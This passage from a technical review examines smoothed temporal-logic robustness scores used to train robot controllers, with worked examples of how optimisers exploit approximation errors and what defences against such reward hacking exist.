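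Meng and Fan compared the two approaches on six simulated tasks. They trained SAC with three different rewards: a hand-written one, the robustness score, and plain success or failure. None of the three was consistently best. On tasks with simple dynamics or simple formulas, the best SAC controller did about as well as the network trained by backpropagation. On the harder tasks, the backpropagation network satisfied the formula 10 to 40% more often during training, and it took about half the time to train. Meng and Fan suspect their method did better because it uses the dynamics and the gradient of the formula. SAC uses neither, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

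### An unsound reward on six simulated robots

Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward doesn't have to be sound. They start from the identity $\min(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}(a + b - |a-b|)$ and extend it to $n$ margins:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i a_i - \delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)\Big),$$

where δ is a log-sum-exp approximation of the difference between the largest and smallest margin, and erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 for positive inputs. "Or" is the mirror image, and the temporal operators follow from "and" and "or". They call the score SSS, for "smoothened summation subtraction", and use μ = 0.3.

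SSS is an average with a penalty for uneven margins. Singh and Saha prove that it is positive if all margins are positive, and negative if their sum is negative. If some margins are negative but the sum is positive, the score can still be positive. They call this "aggregate soundness". A positive score therefore guarantees only that the average margin is positive.

They also state that the score becomes the true minimum as its parameters grow, which is true for two margins but not for three. For margins of −0.1, 1 and 1, the limit is (1.9 − 1.1)/3 = 0.27. The true minimum is negative, so this positive score wrongly indicates success, and no parameter setting corrects it.

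In their table of properties, they also list log-sum-exp as staying between the smallest and largest margin, and as not rewarding an improvement to one of several equal margins. Both entries are wrong by the paper's own definitions. The log-sum-exp minimum of equal margins lies below their shared value, and it rises when any one of them improves, as SSS does.

They argue that soundness can be dropped because a designer can teach the same behaviour with a strict specification, which gives negative scores, or a relaxed one, which gives positive scores, so the sign of the reward doesn't matter for learning. This holds if the strict and relaxed scores differ by a constant and all episodes are equally long. But the difference between SSS and the exact robustness isn't constant.

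For example, take one requirement for speed and one for safety. A fast motion with a speed margin of 1 and a safety margin of −0.1 scores 0.252. A slower one with margins of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.248. The learner gets slightly more reward for the motion that violates the safety requirement. (Much faster motions don't gain further. Once the speed margin exceeds the safety margin by about 1.8, more speed lowers the score.)

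Time windows weaken the penalty too. Singh and Saha compute a reward at every step from the most recent part of the trajectory. If "always safe" covers 21 samples, one violation affects 21 consecutive rewards. Suppose the margin is −0.1 at the violation and 0.5 at every other sample. The exact score loses 0.6 at each of the 21 steps, or 12.6 in total. SSS loses about 0.72 in total, because it averages the violation with 20 safe samples.

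They trained SAC controllers on six locomotion tasks from gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The specifications require each robot to reach a minimum speed within a time window, and all except HalfCheetah's also require it to stay within a safe range of heights or joint angles. They tested each controller 100 times and counted a test as safe if the exact robustness of the safety requirement stayed positive throughout the episode. Each table cell gives the mean distance covered and the number of safe tests.

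| Task | Exact robustness | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 / 99 | 12.7 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 | 14.0 / 100 | 17.3 / 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 / 99 | 40.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 38.6 / 100 | 85.0 / 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 / 99 | −0.1 / 0 | −0.1 / 0 | −4.5 / 94 | 18.7 / 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 / 100 | 0.8 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 0.1 / 3 | 7.2 / 99 |
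| Humanoid | 6.7 / 99 | 18.4 / 100 | 2.3 / 100 | 7.9 / 100 | 26.8 / 100 |

SSS covered the greatest distance in every task and succeeded in 499 of its 500 safety tests, compared with 496 for the exact robustness. That difference is too small to mean anything, but the SSS result shows that an unsound reward can produce a controller that is almost always safe.

The figures don't show that soundness is unimportant in general, because in most of these tasks a robot that falls can't keep moving forward, so the speed requirement already rewards staying upright. Gym's standard versions of Hopper, Ant, Walker and Humanoid also end the episode when the robot falls. If Singh and Saha kept that rule in training, the learner lost all later rewards after a fall, whatever the score. Swimmer has no such rule, and it is the only task in which the SSS controller violated the safety requirement. One violation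 in 100 is weak evidence, but Singh and Saha say that Swimmer's safety requirement is stricter and easy to meet when the robot hardly moves. A task in which the robot could save time by cutting through an obstacle would be a harder test, since speed and safety would conflict.

The comparison also has problems. Singh and Saha tuned SSS on Hopper, one of the six test tasks, but took the parameters of the other scores from earlier papers. The 100 tests vary the starting conditions of a trained controller, but the table does not report the spread across repeated training runs, which can differ a lot in reinforcement learning.

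Log-sum-exp did especially badly, probably because it ran at β = 1. If Hopper stands still with a speed margin of −0.5, a height margin of 0.55 and an angle margin of 1, "eventually fast" over 16 samples scores −0.5 + log(16) = 2.27, and "always safe" over 21 samples scores −2.99. At the conjunction, the speed requirement receives only 0.5% of the derivative, so moving faster barely raises the reward. The reward is also about −3 at every step, so if falling ends the episode, falling early avoids further negative rewards. This would explain why the Hopper and Walker controllers were never safe, but it doesn't fit Humanoid, where the log-sum-exp controller stayed safe in every test.

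The results also weaken the case for smoothness itself. The exact robustness, which isn't smooth, beat the smooth log-sum-exp score in distance on five of the six tasks. It also led to the largest average exact margin on Walker, 0.71 compared with 0.59 for SSS. Singh and Saha name only Ant and Humanoid as tasks where SSS didn't have the best average margin, so they overlooked Walker.

### Neural controllers trained by gradient

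Meng and Fan trained with log-sum-exp at β = 500 for both minima and maxima. With at most 26 samples, the error at one node is at most 0.0065. They tested the networks by measuring the share of short trajectory segments that satisfy the formula, but they don't say whether the test code used true minima and maxima. At β = 500, that choice would affect only the results for trajectories very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula.

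The loss uses a target of 0.5, which is much larger than the smoothing error. When Meng and Fan lowered the target to zero in the driving task, the satisfaction rate on validation data dropped from 95.7% to 78.8%, whereas changing β between 10 and 10,000 made little difference. With a target of zero, the loss stops correcting a trajectory as soon as it barely satisfies the formula, and a trajectory from a slightly different starting point may then violate it. A target well above zero therefore leaves a margin for such differences as well as for the smoothing error.

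In testing, the network replans at every step and the robot executes only the first control of each plan. On its own, the network beat the best other method by 20% on a ship-tracking task, 45% on robot navigation and 8% on a robot arm. These comparisons exclude a sampling-based planner, which did slightly better than the network on ship tracking and robot navigation. On the three simpler tasks, the network was within 3% of the best.

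Meng and Fan add a backup policy for plans that violate the formula. It tries many combinations of the first few actions, lets the network complete each trajectory, and chooses the one with the highest robustness. If none satisfies the whole formula, it looks for one that at least satisfies the safety requirements. They tested this on ships that met larger and displaced obstacles, unlike those in training:

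| | Safe | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6% | 54% |
| Network with backup policy | 100% | 85% |

So the safety in this test came almost entirely from the search at run time. Meng and Fan also prove a lower bound on the probability that the search finds a solution, but the bound is very weak. For a single control between −1 and 1 with five possible values, a ten-step plan and a tolerance of 0.1 around a satisfying plan, the bound is only 0.000006.

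The end-to-end planner by Ye and colleagues also uses log-sum-exp, with β = 300. Its success rates use the same criteria as the ablation on β. Ye and colleagues define satisfaction by the exact robustness but don't say whether the evaluation code uses it.

| Success rate (%) | Familiar layouts, new tasks | New layout 1 | New layout 2 | New layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 71.0 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
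| Planner with repair | 88.0 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 23.0 |

The repair step checks a short stretch of the path ahead. If the vehicle would collide, exceed its limits or have negative robustness there, the software searches for a new segment by randomly growing a tree of short movements. The search requires the obstacles' locations, which the network gets only from the images.

The gap between familiar and new layouts is far larger than any difference β made in the paper's ablation. A more accurate score can't close this gap, because the network bases its proposed paths on an incorrect interpretation of the layout. The paper's introduction describes a trajectory "guaranteed to satisfy" the specification, but the success rates contradict this.

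*STLCG++* applies the gradient at run time instead of during training. It uses the gradient of the STL score to steer the 200 denoising steps of a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise and was already trained to produce 80-step paths. Of the generated trajectories, 52.34% satisfied a formula with "until" and 62.50% satisfied one with "and". These percentages correspond to 67 and 80 trajectories in one batch of 128, so the difference could be due to chance.

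None of these three methods guarantees that the controller satisfies its formula. Using a lower bound such as LB4TL wouldn't guarantee it by itself either, because the network could still violate the formula from a new starting point.

### Constraints inside the network

*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the requirements into the network as constraints. The network's last layer, BarrierNet, solves a small quadratic program at every time step. The program finds a control close to the one the earlier layers produce, subject to the robot's input limits and barrier constraints derived from the formula. The solution is differentiable, so the layer is used during both training and run time.

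Suppose a robot is 3 metres outside a goal region and has to enter it within 6 seconds. Its goal margin $h$ starts at −3. The layer can enforce

$$h(x_t) + 3.5 - 0.6\,t \ge 0.$$

This holds at the start with half a metre to spare. After 3 seconds the robot must be within 1.7 metres of the region, and after 6 seconds it must be at least 0.1 metres inside. For each starting point, the earlier layers learn the two numbers in such constraints and how strongly the robot has to react as it approaches a limit.

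The training score is sign-preserving and smooth almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues combine it with a measure of whether the quadratic program has a solution. In an earlier version, they trained on robustness alone, and conflicts between the constraints and tight input limits often stopped training early. They report that in simulation the new method keeps robustness high under tight limits and does much better than controllers with fixed parameters.

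The guarantee applies only to formulas built from "eventually" and "always" over conjunctions of predicates, without "or", "until" or nested temporal operators. Every starting point must allow a satisfying trajectory, and the quadratic program must have a solution at every step. The underlying theorem also requires the constraints to hold at every instant, but the controller solves the program only at sampled times and keeps the control constant in between.

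Where these conditions hold, the constraints ensure that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and the score only affects which satisfying trajectory the controller selects. An error in the score could then reduce the margin or efficiency, but it couldn't make the controller select a trajectory that violates the formula.

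## How an optimiser or a policy exploits the gap

An optimiser that searches for high scores also finds trajectories on which the score is too high, because an overestimate raises the score just as a better margin does. It can find them by following the gradient, without any information about the error.

### What the smoothed score pays for

The log-sum-exp smooth maximum of $n$ samples with the same margin $a$ is $a + \log(n)/\beta$, so each doubling of $n$ adds $\log(2)/\beta$. At β = 10 this is 0.069. With margins in metres, a robot that waits just short of its goal gains as much by waiting twice as long as by moving about 7 centimetres closer, although waiting never completes the task.

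Suppose a drone has to fly through a ring at some point in a window of 51 samples, and can hover in front of the ring but not inside it. On a successful flight it has a margin of 0.1 at one sample and −1 at the other 50. At β = 10 this flight scores

$$0.1 + \frac{1}{10}\log\big(1 + 50e^{-11}\big) \approx 0.10.$$

If the drone instead hovers 0.05 metres short for the whole window, it scores 0.34, as in the earlier 51-sample near miss. Maximising the score would select this failed flight. The successful flight scores higher only if $\log(51)/\beta$ is less than 0.15, the difference between the two exact values, which requires β above about 26. The near miss still has a positive score until β reaches 79. Between these two values of β, maximising the score selects the right trajectory, but a constraint that the score be at least zero accepts both.

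If the drone hovers for 50 samples and then flies through, it scores 0.350, only 0.007 more than for hovering alone, whereas the exact robustness rises by 0.15. Log-sum-exp is monotone, so completing the task never lowers the score, but a small penalty on effort would be enough to keep the drone hovering.

The softmax-weighted minimum instead rewards driving through an obstacle at speed, because it is a weighted average in which safe samples offset those in collision. In a window of 100 samples with β = 5, a robot that spends four samples at a depth of 0.1 metres inside an obstacle, and has 1 metre of clearance at every other sample, scores −0.002. If it crosses fast enough to be inside at only one sample, the score rises to +0.22.

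Because this function isn't monotone, the robot can raise the score further by staying closer to the obstacle afterwards. The best clearance for the other 99 samples is about 0.63 metres, which gives a score of 0.43. A collision-free path that always keeps 0.3 metres away scores only 0.3.

### Temporal logic policy search and its invariance claim

Li, Ma and Belta claim in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that smoothing leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their algorithm, temporal logic policy search, learns a controller without a model of the robot. The formulas are written in truncated linear temporal logic, which has no explicit time windows but gives the same nested minima and maxima as STL.

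The controller draws its action at time $t$ from a normal distribution with mean $K_t s_t + k_t$ and covariance $C_t$, where $s_t$ is the state. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Run the current controller to collect a batch of trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, find a nearby one with a higher log-sum-exp score, using sequential quadratic programming. A limit on the distance between the two stands in for the unknown dynamics.
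3. Fit a normal distribution to the improved trajectories.
4. Give the original trajectories more weight if they are likely under this distribution, and update $k_t$ and $C_t$ from the weighted batch. The feedback terms $K_t$ stay fixed.

The smoothed score is used only in the second stage, but it determines where the whole batch moves. If lingering raises the score, the improved trajectories linger, and the controller shifts towards the samples that resemble them.

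The paper's overview states that the optimal points "remain invariant" under smoothing. The lemma is narrower. It proves that when β is at least some constant $B$, every trajectory that maximises the exact robustness also maximises the smoothed score. In the drone example, with only the successful flight and the near miss to choose from, $B$ is about 26, and the overview's claim is false at β = 10.

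For more than two trajectories, the proof sketch doesn't establish that such a constant exists. It considers a single maximum over margins $f_i(x)$, where $x$ is the trajectory and $x^*$ is the best one. Log-sum-exp ranks $x^*$ at least as high as $x$ if

$$\sum_i e^{\beta f_i(x^*)} \ge \sum_i e^{\beta f_i(x)}.$$

Li, Ma and Belta separate out the largest margin at $x^*$ and print the remaining two sums in the wrong order, which is easy to correct. Their next claim, that a suitable $B$ always exists, is harder to fix. It holds for any one trajectory $x$ that is worse than $x^*$, but the required β grows as the exact robustness of $x$ approaches that of $x^*$, and a robot with continuous controls has trajectories arbitrarily close to the best one.

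A small example shows that there may be no single $B$ that works. Suppose one number $x$ between −1 and 1 determines two margins, $0.1 - x^2$ and $-1 + x$. The exact maximum of the two margins is largest at $x = 0$. At that point the first margin has slope 0 and the second has slope 1, so the slope of log-sum-exp equals the weight of the second margin. This weight is positive at every finite β, so the smoothed optimum lies to the right of zero. At β = 10 the shift is only 0.000008, so the lemma is false as stated but nearly true in this case.

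Ties in the exact robustness can also make its maximisers differ from those of log-sum-exp. If one trajectory reaches a margin of 0.1 at a single sample and another holds 0.1 throughout, both maximise the exact robustness, but at any β only the second maximises log-sum-exp. The difference is harmless here because both trajectories complete the task.

A weaker statement does hold in general. Suppose the smoothed score is never more than $O$ above the exact robustness $\rho$ and never more than $D$ below it. If $\hat x$ maximises the smoothed score $\tilde\rho$, then

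$$\rho(\hat x) \ge \tilde\rho(\hat x) - O \ge \tilde\rho(x^*) - O \ge \rho(x^*) - D - O.$$

So optimising the smoothed score loses at most $O + D$ of exact robustness. The same bound holds for averages over rollouts. For the drone, $D$ is zero and $O$ is $\log(51)/\beta$. The best achievable robustness is 0.1, so a β above 39 guarantees that the smoothed optimum completes the task.

According to another lemma in the paper, the gradients of the exact and smoothed scores don't oppose each other once β is large enough. How large β must be also depends on the trajectory. If a robot may go to either of two goals with margins $x$ and $-2x$, then for $x$ between 0 and $0.23/\beta$ the exact gradient with respect to $x$ is positive and the smoothed one is negative. Increasing β narrows this interval but doesn't remove it.

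The experiments don't test the invariance claim, because none of them compares the smoothed optimum with the exact one. In the first task, a simulated car had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. In the second, it had to visit three goals in order. Each iteration used 40 episodes of 200 steps, with β = 9. The car satisfied the first specification after about 30 iterations and the second after about 50. The learning curves show the exact robustness, which rose faster and higher with a larger β, though the gains shrank as β increased. These results are good evidence that the method can learn these tasks.

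It is also unclear which score the first experiment used. The printed formula combines everything into one sum of negative exponentials. This would be right for a specification with only minima, but it turns the maximum in "eventually goal" into a minimum, so the car would have to be in the goal at every step. Without a maximum, that score can't produce a false success. If the software followed the printed formula, the car's success is little evidence about the error at "eventually".

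Singh and Saha nevertheless repeat the claim, citing the paper for "similar semantic guarantees" under smoothing, even though they list log-sum-exp as unsound in their own comparison.

### A path through the forbidden zone

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from Damera and colleagues in October 2026. Besides scoring fixed trajectories, they optimised the path of their simulated unicycle, which must stay out of a red disc until it reaches a green one. The solver minimised effort under the constraint that the smoothed score of each top-level requirement was at least $c$. It made 400 updates along the normalised gradient and adjusted the penalties for unmet constraints every ten updates.

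The starting path cut 0.015 metres into the red disc. The table gives the exact robustness of the returned paths in metres. The generalised-mean score in the table is a successor to the arithmetic-geometric mean and also keeps the sign of the exact robustness. It has two orders, the first setting the type of mean for satisfied conjunctions and the second for violated ones. Orders (0, 1) give a geometric mean and an arithmetic mean, and orders (−10, 10) give values closer to the true minimum.

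| Score in the constraint | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sum-exp | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| Shifted log-sum-exp | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| Generalised mean (0, 1) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Generalised mean (−10, 10) | below 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Sparsemax | 0.087 | 0.248 |

With the plain log-sum-exp score and $c = 0$, the solver returned a path that cut 0.058 metres into the forbidden disc, almost four times as deep as the starting path. Every smoothed constraint held to within 0.0003 metres, so the solver had solved the problem it was given. A shorter path around the disc takes less effort, and the overestimate at "until" allowed the path to enter the disc while still satisfying the smoothed constraints.

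The final depth exceeds the nearly 4 centimetres that the error on the starting path would have allowed. If all 21 candidates in the window still tied, the outer maximum added 0.1, and a score of zero implies that the inner minimum subtracted only about 0.042, compared with 0.062 at the start. The optimiser would then have reduced the inner minimum's underestimate, which had partly offset the outer maximum's overestimate. An error measured on a starting trajectory is therefore a poor guide to the error after optimisation.

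The solver again returned a violating path under the plain score when it started from a path that satisfied the specification with 0.3 metres of clearance, so the violation doesn't depend on starting inside the disc.

The generalised mean avoided this because its sign is always correct, but it failed at $c = 0.2$. With orders (0, 1), the path with 0.3 metres of clearance scores 1.69, so a path that almost touches the disc can easily score 0.2. Only the two lower bounds gave the required margin.

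Damera and colleagues also optimised the robot arm with the plain score, at 16 combinations of pick and handover locations. The violating starting movements already satisfied the constraints, so the first updates only reduced effort. The last two columns are for the 40-second task after 100 updates.

| Exact robustness at the start | First satisfying update, 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | Final exact robustness, median (lowest) | Final effort relative to the start |
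|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.001 (−0.006) | 0.61 |
| −0.10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −0.0005 (−0.15) | 0.50 |

In the second row, one movement at 10 seconds and two at 20 seconds never satisfied the specification, and the medians exclude them. At 40 seconds, every movement satisfied it at some point, but the final median is negative, so at least eight of the 16 violated it again by the end. The worst finished at −0.15, below its starting value.

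Low effort alone doesn't show exploitation. With the generalised mean of orders (0, 1), effort fell to 0.33 of its starting value, and those movements also finished with robustness close to zero, the worst at −0.03. Stopping the solver after 100 updates may therefore partly explain the small violations. That explanation is less convincing for the robustness of −0.15, and it doesn't apply to the unicycle, whose constraints had converged.

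All of this is trajectory optimisation, and no neural network learned anything.

### Whether learned policies do it too

A strong sign that a learned policy is exploiting the gap would be a smoothed score that keeps rising during training while the share of rollouts that satisfy the formula falls. There appears to be no published example of this, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because papers rarely report both quantities for the same policy.

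In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) come close to the necessary set-up. They train policies for a small quadcopter and a robot arm on the plain log-sum-exp score, with gradients from a differentiable physics simulator. They train 64 policies together. Policies that behave similarly share gradients, while a second term pushes the policies apart so that they explore different solutions. They define success as positive exact robustness and measure it on 1,000 new starting conditions for each of six training runs.

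| Task | 64 policies, success (%) | One policy, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter unlocks a zone, enters it and returns home | 87.67 | 0.00 |
| Quadcopter returns a ball into a target | 11.30 | 4.03 |
| Quadcopter removes two of five pillars under a plate | 5.35 | 0.00 |
| Arm returns a ball into a target | 35.78 | 7.78 |

These results show that training on an unsound score can produce policies that complete a task. They don't show whether each failed policy was stuck with a low smoothed score or found a high one on rollouts that violate the formula. Zheng and colleagues report neither the smoothed scores nor the value of β.

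The arm's ball task would be a good place to look for this exploit. Its formula only requires the ball to be in the target at some point within 2.5 seconds. A ball that flies through the target is inside for a few samples, while one that comes to rest beside it could produce dozens of near misses. If the margins were in metres, 50 tied samples at β = 10 would add 0.39 to the score.

Singh and Saha's log-sum-exp policies for Hopper and Walker were never safe, but without the values of the smoothed rewards, one can't tell whether the policies exploited the approximation or failed to learn. Ye and colleagues found lower success rates at β of 10 or less, which would be consistent with exploitation but can't establish it on their own. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their training loss can't guarantee that a policy satisfies the specification, though at β = 500 their policies had little approximation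 error to exploit.

### A hackable proxy

Li, Ma and Belta themselves warn that a capable learner will exploit any flaw in its reward function, which people call reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy π under a proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

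$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The drone example meets this definition at β = 10 if the smoothed score is the proxy and the exact robustness is the true reward. Policy π flies through the ring, and policy π′ hovers in front of it.

Raising β past 26 corrects the ranking of those two policies, but policies that act at random can still be in the wrong order. Suppose a third policy flies through the ring 90% of the time and otherwise stays at a margin of −1 for the whole window. At β = 30, the expected values are:

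| Policy | Completes the task | Exact robustness | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| hovers in front of the ring | never | −0.050 | 0.081 |
| flies through 90% of the time | 90% | −0.010 | 0.003 |

The smoothed reward is higher for the policy that never completes the task. It ranks the policies correctly only when β exceeds about 88. Averaging makes this condition stricter because an average depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

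Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Other unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite.

The theorem doesn't directly cover STL. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action and adds up over time. Robots move in continuous spaces, and robustness depends on the whole trajectory. One could divide the space into cells, include the history in the state and give the robustness score as the reward at the last step. The theorem should then apply, but Skalse and colleagues don't work out this case. The definition doesn't require these assumptions, because it only compares expected values.

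Hackability also doesn't imply that training will lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict and point out that one pair of misranked policies is enough for hackability, even if no learning algorithm would reach them. The unicycle result is stronger in this respect because a solver actually reached the bad solution.

### Defences

Checking the exact robustness catches false successes, whatever the smoothed score. During training, one can compute it for every checkpoint (a saved copy of the controller) and keep the best. In the 40-second arm task, this would have saved a satisfying movement at all 16 locations, even though many of the final movements violated the specification. Zheng and colleagues choose their final policy on separate validation cases and then test it on others. Testing on other cases matters because the best of many checkpoints on one set may have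 done well partly by luck. Selection only helps if training produces a good checkpoint.

Another option is to require the plain log-sum-exp score to exceed its worst-case overestimate, $O$. Each top-level requirement in the unicycle task has at most one maximum on any path, so $O$ is 0.1 metres. Requiring a score of 0.2 therefore guarantees a robustness of 0.1, and the returned trajectory had a robustness of 0.146. The shifted score works at least as well. Adding a constant to every input of log-sum-exp adds the same constant to its output, so shifting every maximum lowers the final score by at most $O$. The shifted score is therefore positive for every trajectory that passes the raised threshold, and it may accept others.

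Annealing β narrows the gap late in training but doesn't close it at any finite β. By the time the gap narrows, the controller may have learned to wait in front of the ring. The log-sum-exp gradient still favours moving the waiting drone forward, so the controller may recover.

A lower bound rules out false successes, but it can still rank trajectories in the wrong order. For the drone, with β = 10 and the same worst-case error for sparsemax as for log-sum-exp, the scores are:

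| Score for "eventually through the ring" | Flies through once | Hovers in front |
|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 0.100 | −0.050 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| Mellowmax | −0.293 | −0.050 |
| Sparsemax lower bound | −0.293 | −0.050 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.099 | −0.050 |

Mellowmax and the sparsemax bound both score hovering higher. Subtracting a constant from log-sum-exp removes the false success but not the incentive to linger, so a policy trained to maximise either bound could still learn to wait. Its score would be negative, though, so the designer could see that it had failed. The softmax-weighted mean ranks the two trajectories correctly, but it isn't monotone and can give the wrong incentive elsewhere.

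A positive average score doesn't show that any particular rollout satisfies the formula, even when the score is the exact robustness. If 90 rollouts have a robustness of 0.2 and ten have −0.8, the average is 0.1 and one in ten violates the formula. When the robustness can't exceed $R$, a positive average $\mu$ implies only that at least a fraction $\mu/R$ of the rollouts satisfy the formula. The average exact robustness can even be higher for a policy that fails than for one that usually succeeds. If the drone's third policy flew through the ring 85% of the time instead of 90%, its average would be −0.065, below the −0.05 for hovering.

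Computing a loss such as $\max(0, m - \rho)$ for each rollout before averaging prevents good rollouts from compensating for bad ones. If $m$ is positive and the average loss over a batch is zero, every rollout in that batch satisfies the formula, provided $\rho$ is exact or a lower bound. Rollouts from new starting points still need to be tested. If 1,000 independent test rollouts all have positive exact robustness, the violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for starting conditions drawn in the same way as those in the test.
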